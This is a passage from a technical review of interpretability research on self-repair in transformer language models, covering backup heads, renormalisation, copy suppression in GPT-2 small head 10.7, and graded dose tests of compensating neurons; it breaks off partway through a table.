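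Rushing and Nanda had expected single heads to give clearer results than whole layers, but the results were no clearer. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanism or follow simple rules. Differences in method may partly explain the contrast with Chinchilla's neat line at layer 23. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements for each prompt, used a single type of prompt, and tracked the token that the model ranked first. Rushing and Nanda tracked the token that actually came next, which the model often does not expect in ordinary text.

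### Newer and larger models

Gupta and colleagues found compensation on the name task in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B, and the Pythia and OPT model families. They separated the heads that suppress the answer from all other components, which shows how much of the repair comes from other parts contributing more. When they ablated ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the network recovered 0.97 logits. Components other than the suppressing heads supplied a net 0.51 of this.

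In Pythia, this part of the response was much smaller in larger models. Gupta and colleagues ablated enough heads in each model to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then subtracted what the model recovered because the suppressing heads had less effect. Other attention heads compensated for about 80% of the remaining loss in the 410-million-parameter model and about 9% in the 12-billion-parameter model.

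The heads of the large model still responded, despite the small figure. When Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their original outputs, the damage to the 12-billion-parameter model grew by about 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all its attention heads was only 0.07. Changes in other heads may have cancelled much of the useful response, though Gupta and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference. Cancellation is plausible because many heads were involved. In the largest model, 34 heads were needed to account for 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

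Compensation also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make models cheaper to run, but used deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the score fell by only 0.54. The heads were still active, so the result can't be an artifact of replacing their output with zeros.

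Whole layers respond to one another in newer models too, even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which successive layers write. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly undid what the previous one had written. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned.

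Patrawala and colleagues then varied how much of a layer's output reached the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer wrote in the missing direction instead, especially in the earlier layers.

Erasure alone would only bring the opposition to zero. If the next layer then writes some of the missing content, it must get that content from elsewhere in the residual stream, as in the self-repair circuit. Patrawala and colleagues are more cautious, noting that complete removal puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, and that the boost may be unrelated to the correction they found in intact models.

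*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests whether any large disturbance triggers compensation, whatever the ablated part was doing. It studies an image model that combines attention with another kind of layer. The controls disturb the network at the same place and by the same amount as a real ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the removed block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

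Some of what researchers call compensation does not involve a response to the ablation. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models that process both images and text choose between what an image shows and what they learned in training. Ablating a group of heads changed some of the answers. In 85.5% of those cases in Qwen-VL 7B and 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, ablating any single head from the group left the answer unchanged. But single ablations still reduced the model's preference for its original answer. An answer changes only when the preference crosses a threshold, so several heads that each contribute a little could produce this result without any of them adjusting when another is ablated.

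### Why training might produce compensation

McGrath and colleagues point out that the hydra effect protects a model against damage that never occurs in use, which looks like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes backup heads to form, since it would make such protection useful during training. But Chinchilla's developers used neither dropout nor the related methods that randomly skip whole layers.

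Dropout is also an imperfect explanation for self-repair in models that were trained with it. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) explains that ordinary dropout switches off individual units, whereas its proposed method, DropHead, switches off whole attention heads. Ordinary dropout therefore prepares a network for small losses scattered across many heads, which differs from losing one head completely.

Dropout could still encourage redundancy. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half. The paper suggests that each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracks name mover 9.9 as GPT-2 small is trained further on the name task. Self-repair of this head grew steadily until an abrupt shift.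 The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads were responsible, but does not test this.

Patrawala and colleagues found evidence that points the other way. Neighbouring layers opposed each other in all the model families they tested except GPT-2 and Phi, which both have dropout built into their design. Dropout may therefore discourage this kind of correction, though two families are too few to be sure. In OLMo 7B, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training, the opposition was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. The model therefore learned this opposition, which is not an automatic result of adding layers' outputs together.

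McGrath and colleagues conjecture that compensation in models trained without dropout comes from what they call "natural dropout". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, might occasionally break a component. This would do less harm to a network whose other components could take over, so training might favour such networks even if the ability had no value afterwards.

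Heads sometimes lose their functions during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia-160M through 300 billion tokens of training. Head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which had specialised in continuing sequences such as days of the week, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 showed more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

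Natural dropout would produce this pattern, but so would training that gradually moved a job from one head to another. Tigges and colleagues think that self-repair may help keep performance stable, but they leave the mechanism open. The conjecture also has a problem. Real dropout removes different units at every step, so training continually rewards a network for coping without them. If components break only rarely, training puts little pressure on the network to have replacements ready in advance. It could instead adjust other components once the break had raised the loss.

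Compensation may arise even when training doesn't directly reward it. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but after finding that normalisation causes part of the self-repair, they came to suspect that at least some of it is a by-product. Garg and Beck (2026) describe a comparable effect with damaged inputs in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then deleted or replaced some of the numbers. The models could often still predict the right continuation.

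Garg and Beck call this a related but distinct problem, because the damage is in the text and not in the network. In one test they combined the two kinds of damage, ablating half, three quarters or all of the heads in a single layer while the input was also damaged. Averaged over layers, accuracy stayed close to its level without the ablation. The recovery therefore did not depend on the heads of any one layer, but accuracy alone cannot show whether later heads changed their outputs.

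Rushing and Nanda use the iterative inference hypothesis to make sense of the backup heads. Under this hypothesis, each layer improves on the current guess at the next token. If so, an ablation that makes the guess worse leaves more for later layers to correct, and repair would be a by-product of how models form predictions. This could also explain why repair is usually partial, since fewer layers remain and not all of them can do the work of the ablated component.

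The idea has roots in research on image classifiers with residual connections. As McGrath and colleagues recount, Veit, Wilber and Belongie argued in 2016 that such networks behave like ensembles of shallower networks. A signal can pass through each layer or skip it, so a three-layer network contains eight paths, and deleting one layer leaves four intact. Veit and colleagues deleted layers from trained networks and found that the paths that mattered most were short and that layers often did not depend on one another. This explains why a network can survive losing a layer, but not why the remaining layers would contribute more afterwards, which requires them to respond to the loss.

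There is good evidence that language models refine their predictions gradually. Researchers can read off an intermediate prediction by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream partway through. When Csordás and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 70B, the intermediate predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, 2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in several models, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without further training.

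Lad and colleagues also found that models with more layers were more robust, while Gupta and colleagues saw weaker repair in larger Pythia models. Both findings may hold because each layer of a deep model may do a smaller share of the work, so removing one would do less damage even without repair. Gupta and colleagues compared losses of similar size and measured how much each model recovered, so their result is the better test of compensation. It counts against the expectation that models with more layers left to refine their predictions will repair more.

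Heads such as 21.1 in GPT-2 medium provide more specific evidence for the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda call them self-repressing because they contribute less when they receive their own output. That output may signal that the work is complete. But a head never reads its own output in a normal run, so the signal could prevent duplicated work only if later heads also respond to it.

Some computations don't seem to fit the hypothesis at all. For instance, the S-inhibition heads are one step in a longer chain, and it would be inefficient for a model to repeat the whole chain at several depths. Models also don't seem to repair the previous-token and induction heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that models dedicate particular heads to these jobs because so many prompts require them.

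For induction heads, newer evidence makes this less certain. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablating the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour in each model. The damage was only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, which the paper treats as extreme cases of compensation. Other heads may have taken over after the ablation, but larger models have many induction heads, and some may already have been doing the same work.

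## Repair by renormalisation and by released suppression

Removing a head can lower a logit by less than the head directly contributed, even when no other component takes over its job. One reason is that the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before producing logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, which scales up the remaining contributions. Another reason is that some components suppress what earlier ones write, and stop when there is nothing to suppress. Rushing and Nanda's measure counts both as self-repair because it only compares the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct effect.

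### How a smaller divisor raises the remaining logits

When researchers calculate direct effects, they hold the normalisation factor at its value from the intact run. In a real ablation, the factor changes along with the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda work out the consequences for a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia, where attention and the MLP run in parallel. Only the final normalisation comes after such a head, so only it can respond to the head's loss.

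Call the factor $S$ in the intact run and $S'$ in the ablated run. The intact logit is everything the components wrote in favour of the token, divided by $S$. After the ablation, the model takes the same total, adjusts it for the change in the head's output, and divides by $S'$. The old total is now worth $S/S'$ times the original logit. The adjustment is worth $S/S'$ times the change in the head's direct effect, because direct effects use the old divisor. Subtracting the original logit gives

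$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The difference counts as 0.29 of self-repair, although no other component has changed its output. At a ratio of about 1.034 the logit would stay the same, and at a higher ratio it would rise.

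Such a small ratio matters because it multiplies the whole logit, to which many components contribute, and one head's share is small. Rushing and Nanda note that a direct effect above 1 is already significant in many models and rarely reaches 4, whereas two tokens' logits can differ by 10 or more.

This kind of repair does little to help the model answer correctly. A smaller divisor multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it can't change their order. In the example, suppose a wrong token has a logit of 14.7, which the head doesn't affect. Before the ablation, the correct token leads by 0.3. If the factor stayed fixed, the ablation would lower the correct token's logit to 14.5, which is 0.2 behind. Renormalisation raises the two logits to 14.79 and 14.99, so the correct token is still 0.2 behind.

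Scores that compare two tokens are therefore much less sensitive to renormalisation. On the name task, where GPT-2 small's logit for "Mary" is on average 3.56 higher than its logit for "John", a ratio of 1.02 would increase that difference by only about 0.07.

Whether the stream shrinks depends on how well the head's output lines up with the rest. Removing an output $h$ from a stream $r$ changes the squared length from $|r|^2$ to

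$$|r|^2 - 2\,r\cdot h + |h|^2,$$

so the stream gets shorter if $h$ points far enough in the same direction as $r$. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is likely when a head strongly predicts the correct token, because other components are probably predicting it too. An output from an unrelated prompt is unlikely to line up as well, so inserting it doesn't restore the lost length.

They checked this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect clearly. Among the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the ratio was above one for 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

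Zero-ablating one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M shortened the stream by around 5%. In the example above, a reduction of that size would raise the correct token's logit by 0.26, even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda found cases like this, in which zeroing a helpful head increased the correct logit. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three ablation methods changed the factor by similar amounts.

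### How much of the repair is renormalisation?

Rushing and Nanda estimate that renormalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They calculated the repair not explained by later heads and MLPs as a percentage of the direct effect. They again used only the tokens on which each head was most active, and limited each percentage to between 0 and 100.

They regard the 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. The cap also makes the figure ambiguous, because renormalisation often offsets more than the whole direct effect. An average of 30% could mean that it offsets about a third of the loss on most tokens, or all of the loss on 30% of tokens and none on the others.

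The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, since the calculation divides by that effect, but the paper in places describes it as a share of self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the network repairs 0.3, including 0.15 from renormalisation, then renormalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the repair.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models a little further while replacing the normalisation factors, step by step, with fixed averages. Prediction loss on a filtered version of The Pile started between roughly 2.4 and 2.8 and rose by between 0.03 and 0.1.

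They also tested the usual shortcut of calculating direct effects with the factor held fixed. In the original GPT-2 small, this estimate differed by 49% on average from the true direct effect, calculated with the factor free to change. In the modified model the error was zero, because that model has no changing factor. The 49% includes errors in both directions, so it doesn't measure repair, but it shows that the factor is too important to ignore.

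The models predict text almost as well without a changing normalisation factor, which fits Rushing and Nanda's view that repair by renormalisation is a side effect. But the factor does have a use in the intact model. GPT-2 medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, whose large outputs shift all tokens' logits by about the same amount. These outputs have little direct effect on the probabilities, but they lengthen the residual stream vector, so normalisation shrinks the differences between logits and the model becomes less certain.

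When Baroni and colleagues replaced the outputs of three such neurons with averages, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the version with fixed factors. All their modified models were also overconfident. GPT-2 therefore seems to adjust its confidence through the same normalisation that raises the remaining logits after an ablation.

Renormalisation explains less of what the backup heads do. On the name task, Gong and colleagues measured how much more each head mattered after the three name movers were removed. When they held the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model, the eight known backups kept about 80% of this increase. The average change among the other heads fell below zero, so renormalisation had made those heads look slightly more like backups.

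Ahmad and colleagues put renormalisation's share far lower. They studied how three models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, judge whether a statement is true or false. They changed one or two neurons that contribute much to the verdict and measured how the contributions of later neurons changed in response. In each model, they then calculated how much of one prominent neuron's response renormalisation could explain. It could explain at most 4.5%, and at most 0.6% when the altered neurons stayed within their natural range. In half the cases, renormalisation would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction.

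Renormalisation also can't change a contribution from negative to positive, because it multiplies each contribution by a positive number. In Gemma, one neuron lowered the verdict score on true statements by 1.42 logits in the intact model and raised it by 1.22 after the strongest intervention. The neuron, or the components it acts through, must therefore have behaved differently after the intervention.

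The estimates differ partly because the interventions differ. Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron's activation towards its value on the opposite statement, and well past that value in the strongest interventions, rather than deleting it. A new output that opposes the rest of the stream shortens the stream at first, but lengthens it once the output is large enough, because the output's squared length grows faster than the amount it cancels. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew longer as the intervention became stronger, so normalisation weakened the remaining contributions. Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not carry over to deletion, where they would still hold the normalisation factor fixed.

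The two papers also apply the factor to different quantities. In Rushing and Nanda's formula, a ratio of 1.02 adds 2% of the whole logit, or 0.30 in the example. For the Gemma neuron, the same ratio would change a contribution of −1.42 by less than 0.03. The 30% and 4.5% figures are compatible because renormalisation could offset a large part of one head's loss while explaining almost none of the change in any later neuron.

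Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping renormalisation out of an experiment by avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed. When $S' = S$, the first term in the formula disappears and the second is just the change in the head's direct effect. Any remaining repair must come from components whose outputs change after the ablation.

### A suppressor with nothing left to suppress

A later component can change its output after an ablation without taking over the ablated component's function. In Rushing and Nanda's example of partial erasure, a component P adds 1 to a token's logit and a later component N responds by subtracting 0.7. When P is removed, N no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. They call this mechanism anti-erasure, and it is also known as released suppression.

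The measure suggests that the network has repaired 70% of the damage, but nothing is left of what P contributed. P and N together added 0.3 before the removal and add nothing after it. Compare this with a backup component, B, that writes nothing while P is working and adds 0.7 when P is gone:

| | Added to the logit before | Added after removing P | Loss | Self-repair | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
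| N was suppressing P's effect | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | None |
| B takes over from P | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% |

The loss and the self-repair are the same in both rows, but only the backup preserves any of the original contribution. A loss smaller than the direct effect is therefore not enough to show that a behaviour survives. We also need to know how much the components together contributed before the ablation.

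P's importance also differs between the two cases. With the suppressor, 0.7 of P's direct effect of 1 never reached the final score, so the direct effect overstates P's importance and the loss of 0.3 is the better guide. With the backup, P supplied the whole 1 in the intact model, so the loss of 0.3 understates its importance. Researchers often worry that self-repair makes ablation underestimate a component's importance, which is true of backup but not of released suppression.

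McGrath and colleagues found that recovery in Chinchilla at layer 23 came almost entirely from MLPs suppressing the top token less. To the extent that these MLPs had been responding to the ablated layer, they stopped cancelling part of its contribution to the output and did not replace any of it.

On the name task, by contrast, GPT-2 small keeps most of its preference for the right name even without the name movers. Released suppression alone can't explain this, because a suppressor that stops suppressing contributes zero at best. Other heads must be supplying the preference for "Mary", as the backups do, so the name task involves both released suppression and backup heads.

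### Copy suppression in head 10.7

The best-understood suppressor is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

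The head's weights fit this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to a single token with no other information present. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a single token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it attended most strongly to the predicted token.

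These are idealised conditions, so they also looked at ordinary text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, and 80% of the sampled predictions were cases of copy suppression.

To estimate how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, they built a cut-down version of the head that could only do copy suppression. At each position, it used only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these, it kept only the part of the output that lowered that token's own logit, and they replaced everything else with averages. They then measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from the original. The probabilities moved 76.9% less with the cut-down head than when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does, but it doesn't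 predict exactly when the head will suppress a word, or by how much.

Suppression is also useful in an intact model. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, and most other heads have the opposite influence. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form to limit overconfidence, or to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily, but they leave the question open. In either case, the head's normal function is enough to explain its response to an ablation.

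On the name task, the best-known example of self-repair, the name movers raise the logit of the right answer, "Mary", and head 10.7 responds by lowering it. Without the name movers, 10.7 has much less to suppress, so it lowers the logit less. This reduced suppression explains the 39% of self-repair that McDougall and colleagues attribute to the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

Released suppression does not fully explain what head 10.7 does on this task. Wang and colleagues found that its contribution became slightly positive after they removed the name movers, whereas a head that only stopped suppressing would contribute zero. This may be because the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the head begins to suppress "John" more than "Mary", it raises the score while still doing copy suppression.

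Ahmad and colleagues also found that 10.7 stands out on this task. They changed the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by different amounts and measured how ten later heads responded. 10.7's contribution moved against the change seven times as strongly as that of any other head. This is consistent with the 39%, because McDougall and colleagues measured direct contributions after an ablation, while Ahmad and colleagues also counted effects that pass through later components.

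The two negative heads can also compensate for each other, and here a later head does take over. Once 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, the model predicts that word less strongly, so 11.10 has less to suppress. If we ablate 10.7, the prediction stays strong and 11.10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this link accounts for up to half of 10.7's effect on the model's loss through later components.

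Ahmad and colleagues found the same dependence. When they changed the output of 10.7 along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 to the name movers nearly quadrupled, so 10.7 had apparently been absorbing most of that response. The same head can therefore be a released suppressor after one ablation and a backup after another.

### Erasure neurons

Late MLP layers also contain suppressors, and Rushing and Nanda looked for them among individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each of these tokens, they found the neuron that compensated most.

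This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and after the ablation it lowered the logit less. The result favours released suppression, because a backup neuron could also have ranked first, by starting near zero and then raising the logit. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit, so measuring only its total output would have missed the suppression inside it.

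A few of these neurons can do a large share of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models and measured how much each neuron in the last MLP layer compensated, on the tokens where the head mattered most. In Llama-7B, the top neuron of the layer's 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

But the rest of the layer also changes slightly. The researchers estimate that about 60% of the neurons hardly change, while the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel out. The absolute values of these small changes add up to a substantial total. The neurons that compensate most can together contribute more than the layer's total repair, because other neurons offset part of their effect.

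Not all the compensating neurons are suppressors, either. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, the neurons that compensated most had typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model. In Llama-7B, this was true only of the top neuron. The others must have compensated in some other way, perhaps by raising the correct token's logit more than before. Llama-7B is the largest of the four models, so released suppression may not explain most MLP repair in large models.

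The neurons involved also vary from one prompt to another. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most for head 10.11 on each token, no neuron appeared in the list for more than 16% of tokens. The same neurons often recurred within a single prompt, though this observation is informal. The neurons may vary between prompts because each one suppresses a particular group of related tokens, so the response to losing a head depends on what that head was predicting. Head 10.7, by contrast, can suppress almost any word in the vocabulary. Two prompts could therefore show the same amount of repair but involve different neurons.

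## Whether compensating parts switch on or were coupled all along

The term "backup head" suggests a part that does nothing until another part fails. In copy suppression, by contrast, head 10.7 responds to earlier heads all the time, and ablating them only gives it less to suppress. Ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so in both cases the later part still computes the same function of its input. The functions differ in that a recruited part starts to contribute only once much of the earlier part's signal is gone, whereas a part that was coupled all along responds to every change in the signal, including changes from one sentence to the next in normal use.

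This distinction matters for modularity. If a compensating part switches on only after ablation, we could describe what it does in the intact model without mentioning the part it backs up. If the two were coupled all along, the compensating part takes the other part's output as one of its ordinary inputs, so a full description has to include that other part.

Suppose a later head adds nothing to a logit in the intact model and adds 1 after an earlier part is deleted. The head may have switched on, or its contribution may rise steadily as the earlier part's signal falls. We can't tell which from only two measurements, but we can find out by weakening the earlier part instead of removing it. With half of the signal gone, a head that responds in proportion adds 0.5, while a switch adds either nothing or the full 1.

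### Turning a deletion into a dose

Ahmad and colleagues ran a graded test of this kind on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model classified statements as true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". The score compares the average logits of words like "True" and "False" at the position just after "Answer:", and is positive when the model classifies the statement correctly. The experiments used only pairs that the model classified correctly, between 478 and 598 for each model.

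In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement lowered the score by 53–57%. The graded test shifts the core's activations towards those values in steps.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on its false partner. At dose +1 it keeps its natural value, 3. At dose −1 it takes the partner's value, 1, so its signal is inverted. At dose 0 it sits halfway between them, at 2, and no longer indicates which of the two statements the model is reading. In general, if $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the natural one, the activation at dose $\lambda$ is

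$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

Ordinary ablations can also be placed on this axis, because rearranging the formula shows that replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives a dose of $2(m - v)/\Delta$. Setting the example neuron to zero on the true statement is therefore a dose of −2, twice as far from neutral as full inversion. On the false statement $\Delta$ has the opposite sign, so zero is a dose of +2 and exaggerates the neuron's normal signal. Zeroing this neuron would therefore push the model towards "false" on both statements.

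Mean ablation gives a dose of about zero on average if the reference statements are half true and half false. But the formula divides by the difference between the two activations, so a pair with similar activations can receive a very large dose; the largest in Ahmad and colleagues' data was 5.1. Resampling from the same task gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement came from a statement of the same kind. Some of the variation McGrath and colleagues saw between replacement prompts may therefore have been variation in dose.

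This conversion is exact for a neuron because its activation is a single number. A head outputs a vector of many numbers, and the zero vector may not lie on the line between its outputs for two prompts. Deleting the head can therefore move its output off that line.

### Measuring a part inside the disturbed network

Setting the core's dose is only the first of two interventions. The second measures what some later part, $r$, contributes while the core is at that dose. Ahmad and colleagues run the partner statement with its own core at the same dose and record the activation of $r$. They then insert that activation into the run on the original statement. If $D(\lambda)$ is the score with the core at dose $\lambda$, the contribution of $r$ is

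$$E_r(\lambda) = D(\lambda) - D(\lambda \mid r \text{ swapped}).$$

The core is at the same dose in both terms, so the damage from moving it cancels out. The swap erases only the information in $r$ about which statement is true. The result is positive when $r$ supports the correct verdict and negative when $r$ opposes it. This measure includes the effects $r$ has through later components, unlike the direct effects used in most studies of self-repair.

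We can work out what to expect if everything responds in proportion. At dose $\lambda$, the core's activation is $m - \lambda\Delta/2$ on the original statement and $m + \lambda\Delta/2$ on the partner, a difference of $-\lambda\Delta$. Suppose the activation of $r$ changes by $g$ for each unit of the core's activation, and a further difference $d$ between the statements reaches $r$ by other routes. If each unit of $r$ moves the score by $w$, then

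$$E_r(\lambda) = w(d - g\lambda\Delta) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The first term, own, is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The second is the gain, $\gamma_r$, times the dose. The gain measures how much of the core's signal passes through $r$, and with what sign. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative gain a counterweight, because it contributes more to the verdict as the core's signal weakens. A part with a positive gain is a relay. It passes the signal on, so it contributes less as the signal weakens.

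Take a counterweight with an own of 1 and a gain of −1, and compare it with a switch that turns on when the dose falls below 0.25:

| Dose | Core's signal | Counterweight adds | Switch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | Half strength | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | Removed | 1 | 1 |
| −½ | Half inverted | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | Inverted | 2 | 1 |

Comparing only the intact model with one whose signal is gone gives the same two values, 0 and 1, for both parts. The counterweight looks inactive in the intact model because the core's signal subtracts 1 logit, cancelling the 1 logit of evidence the counterweight gets from elsewhere. Its gain is −1 at every dose, so the coupling was the same before the intervention as after it.

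This counterweight is also a substitute, because it supplies 1 logit of correct evidence when the core supplies none. A part can therefore be coupled all along and still be a backup. If own were 0 and the gain were the same, the part would go from −1 to 0, which is released suppression. Its contribution would rise by the same amount, but nothing would replace what the core had supplied. The gain shows whether a response was already in place, and own shows whether the part supplies any correct evidence without the core.

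Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral, from Ahmad and colleagues' results, is much like the toy case. It has an own of 0.095 and a gain of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.1 logits once the core's signal is gone.

### What the graded test found

Ahmad and colleagues chose which parts to test by searching the weights for directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. A direction is a fixed vector that a unit writes to the residual stream. Most of the units were neurons, and the rest were single output channels of attention heads or patterns extracted from weight matrices. Of the chosen directions, 81 come after the core, so they can respond to it.

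They fitted a line to each direction's contribution at doses +1, 0 and −1, with a single gain but separate intercepts for true and false statements. The gain was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They then tested the lines at doses of +½ and −½, which they had not used for fitting. The lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance.

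The figure of 68 counts directions that respond to the core, whether or not they do so in a straight line. One counterweight in Mistral is included even though its line predicts the half doses no better than its average would. Across all the directions, a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows a smooth response but not that a line describes it better than other smooth curves. However, the curvature is slight, and allowing for it changes the typical gain by less than 3%.

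The fit doesn't have to be exact to rule out an abrupt switch. A line fitted to the switch in the table would miss the value at dose +½ by about 40% of the switch's range, while the lines fitted to the real data missed the values at the half doses by a median of 9%. But the measured points are averages over hundreds of pairs, and an average could rise smoothly even if a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Ruling this out would require curves for individual pairs.

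Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of a coupling that already exists. "Release" describes most of their counterweights well, because few supply anything in the core's place. The fitted own term is zero or negative for nearly two thirds of the 52, and it exceeds 0.02 logits for only three, all in Mistral. Two of these already supported the verdict in the intact model. With the core's signal gone, most counterweights only weakened their opposition or did almost nothing.

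A counterweight that still opposes the verdict at dose 0 may also be opposing what other components write, since the core carries only a little over half of the verdict. This fits the estimate that the core accounts for a median of 39% of what these directions contribute in the intact model.

Some counterweights start to support the correct verdict at more extreme doses. One Qwen neuron's summed contribution on true and false statements went from −5.7 logits in the intact model to +8.7 at dose −7. However, the neuron still opposed the correct verdict at dose −1, and by dose −3 the model was already answering wrongly. At such doses the core strongly favours the wrong answer, so anything that opposes the core supports the right one by resisting a false signal rather than replacing a missing one.

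A Gemma neuron is a better example of useful compensation, because it helps while the model still answers correctly. With the core fully inverted, the score on true statements was 1.55, and swapping this neuron lowered it to 1.08. Swapping the equivalent neuron in Llama changed the score by only 0.02. Even the Gemma neuron pushed slightly against the verdict at dose 0, so it too helps more when the core's signal is inverted than when it is missing.

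### Evidence from the weights, and its limits

If the coupling was there all along, it should be visible in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the vectors that determine what each later direction reads. The more closely the two aligned, the larger the direction's gain tended to be, whatever its sign, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The comparison can't predict the size of a gain or distinguish counterweights from relays. It also correlates about as well with how much a direction contributes in the intact model as it does with the gain.

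The alignment also provides less support for a standing coupling than it might seem to, because a part that switched on abruptly would also need weights that line up with what the core writes in order to read the core's signal. The alignment shows which parts the core can influence, but only the graded test gives evidence about how they respond.

The response doesn't depend on fine-tuning. The main counterweights also responded when Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the base versions of the four models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Many of the same directions also responded to a different perturbation, which the researchers had trained to flip the verdict.

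The study is also limited because all four models did the same task and the measurements come from a single token position. The list includes only directions whose effect on vocabulary is easy to read, which a compensating part may not have. This selection also affects the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays, so the ratio is not an estimate for whole models. In Mistral, moving both core neurons together at the weaker doses produced a larger response than the sum of their separate responses, so a line for each neuron would not describe the pair. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out a part that has almost no coupling in the intact model and activates only after an ablation.

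### The backup heads under a graded test

The name task in GPT-2 small is a useful check, because other researchers had already chosen the model, the task and the heads. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged and treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the circuit are in later layers and can respond. Seven of them had a gain reliably different from zero and a response close enough to a line, and all seven were counterweights:

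| Head | Role in the circuit | Gain | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
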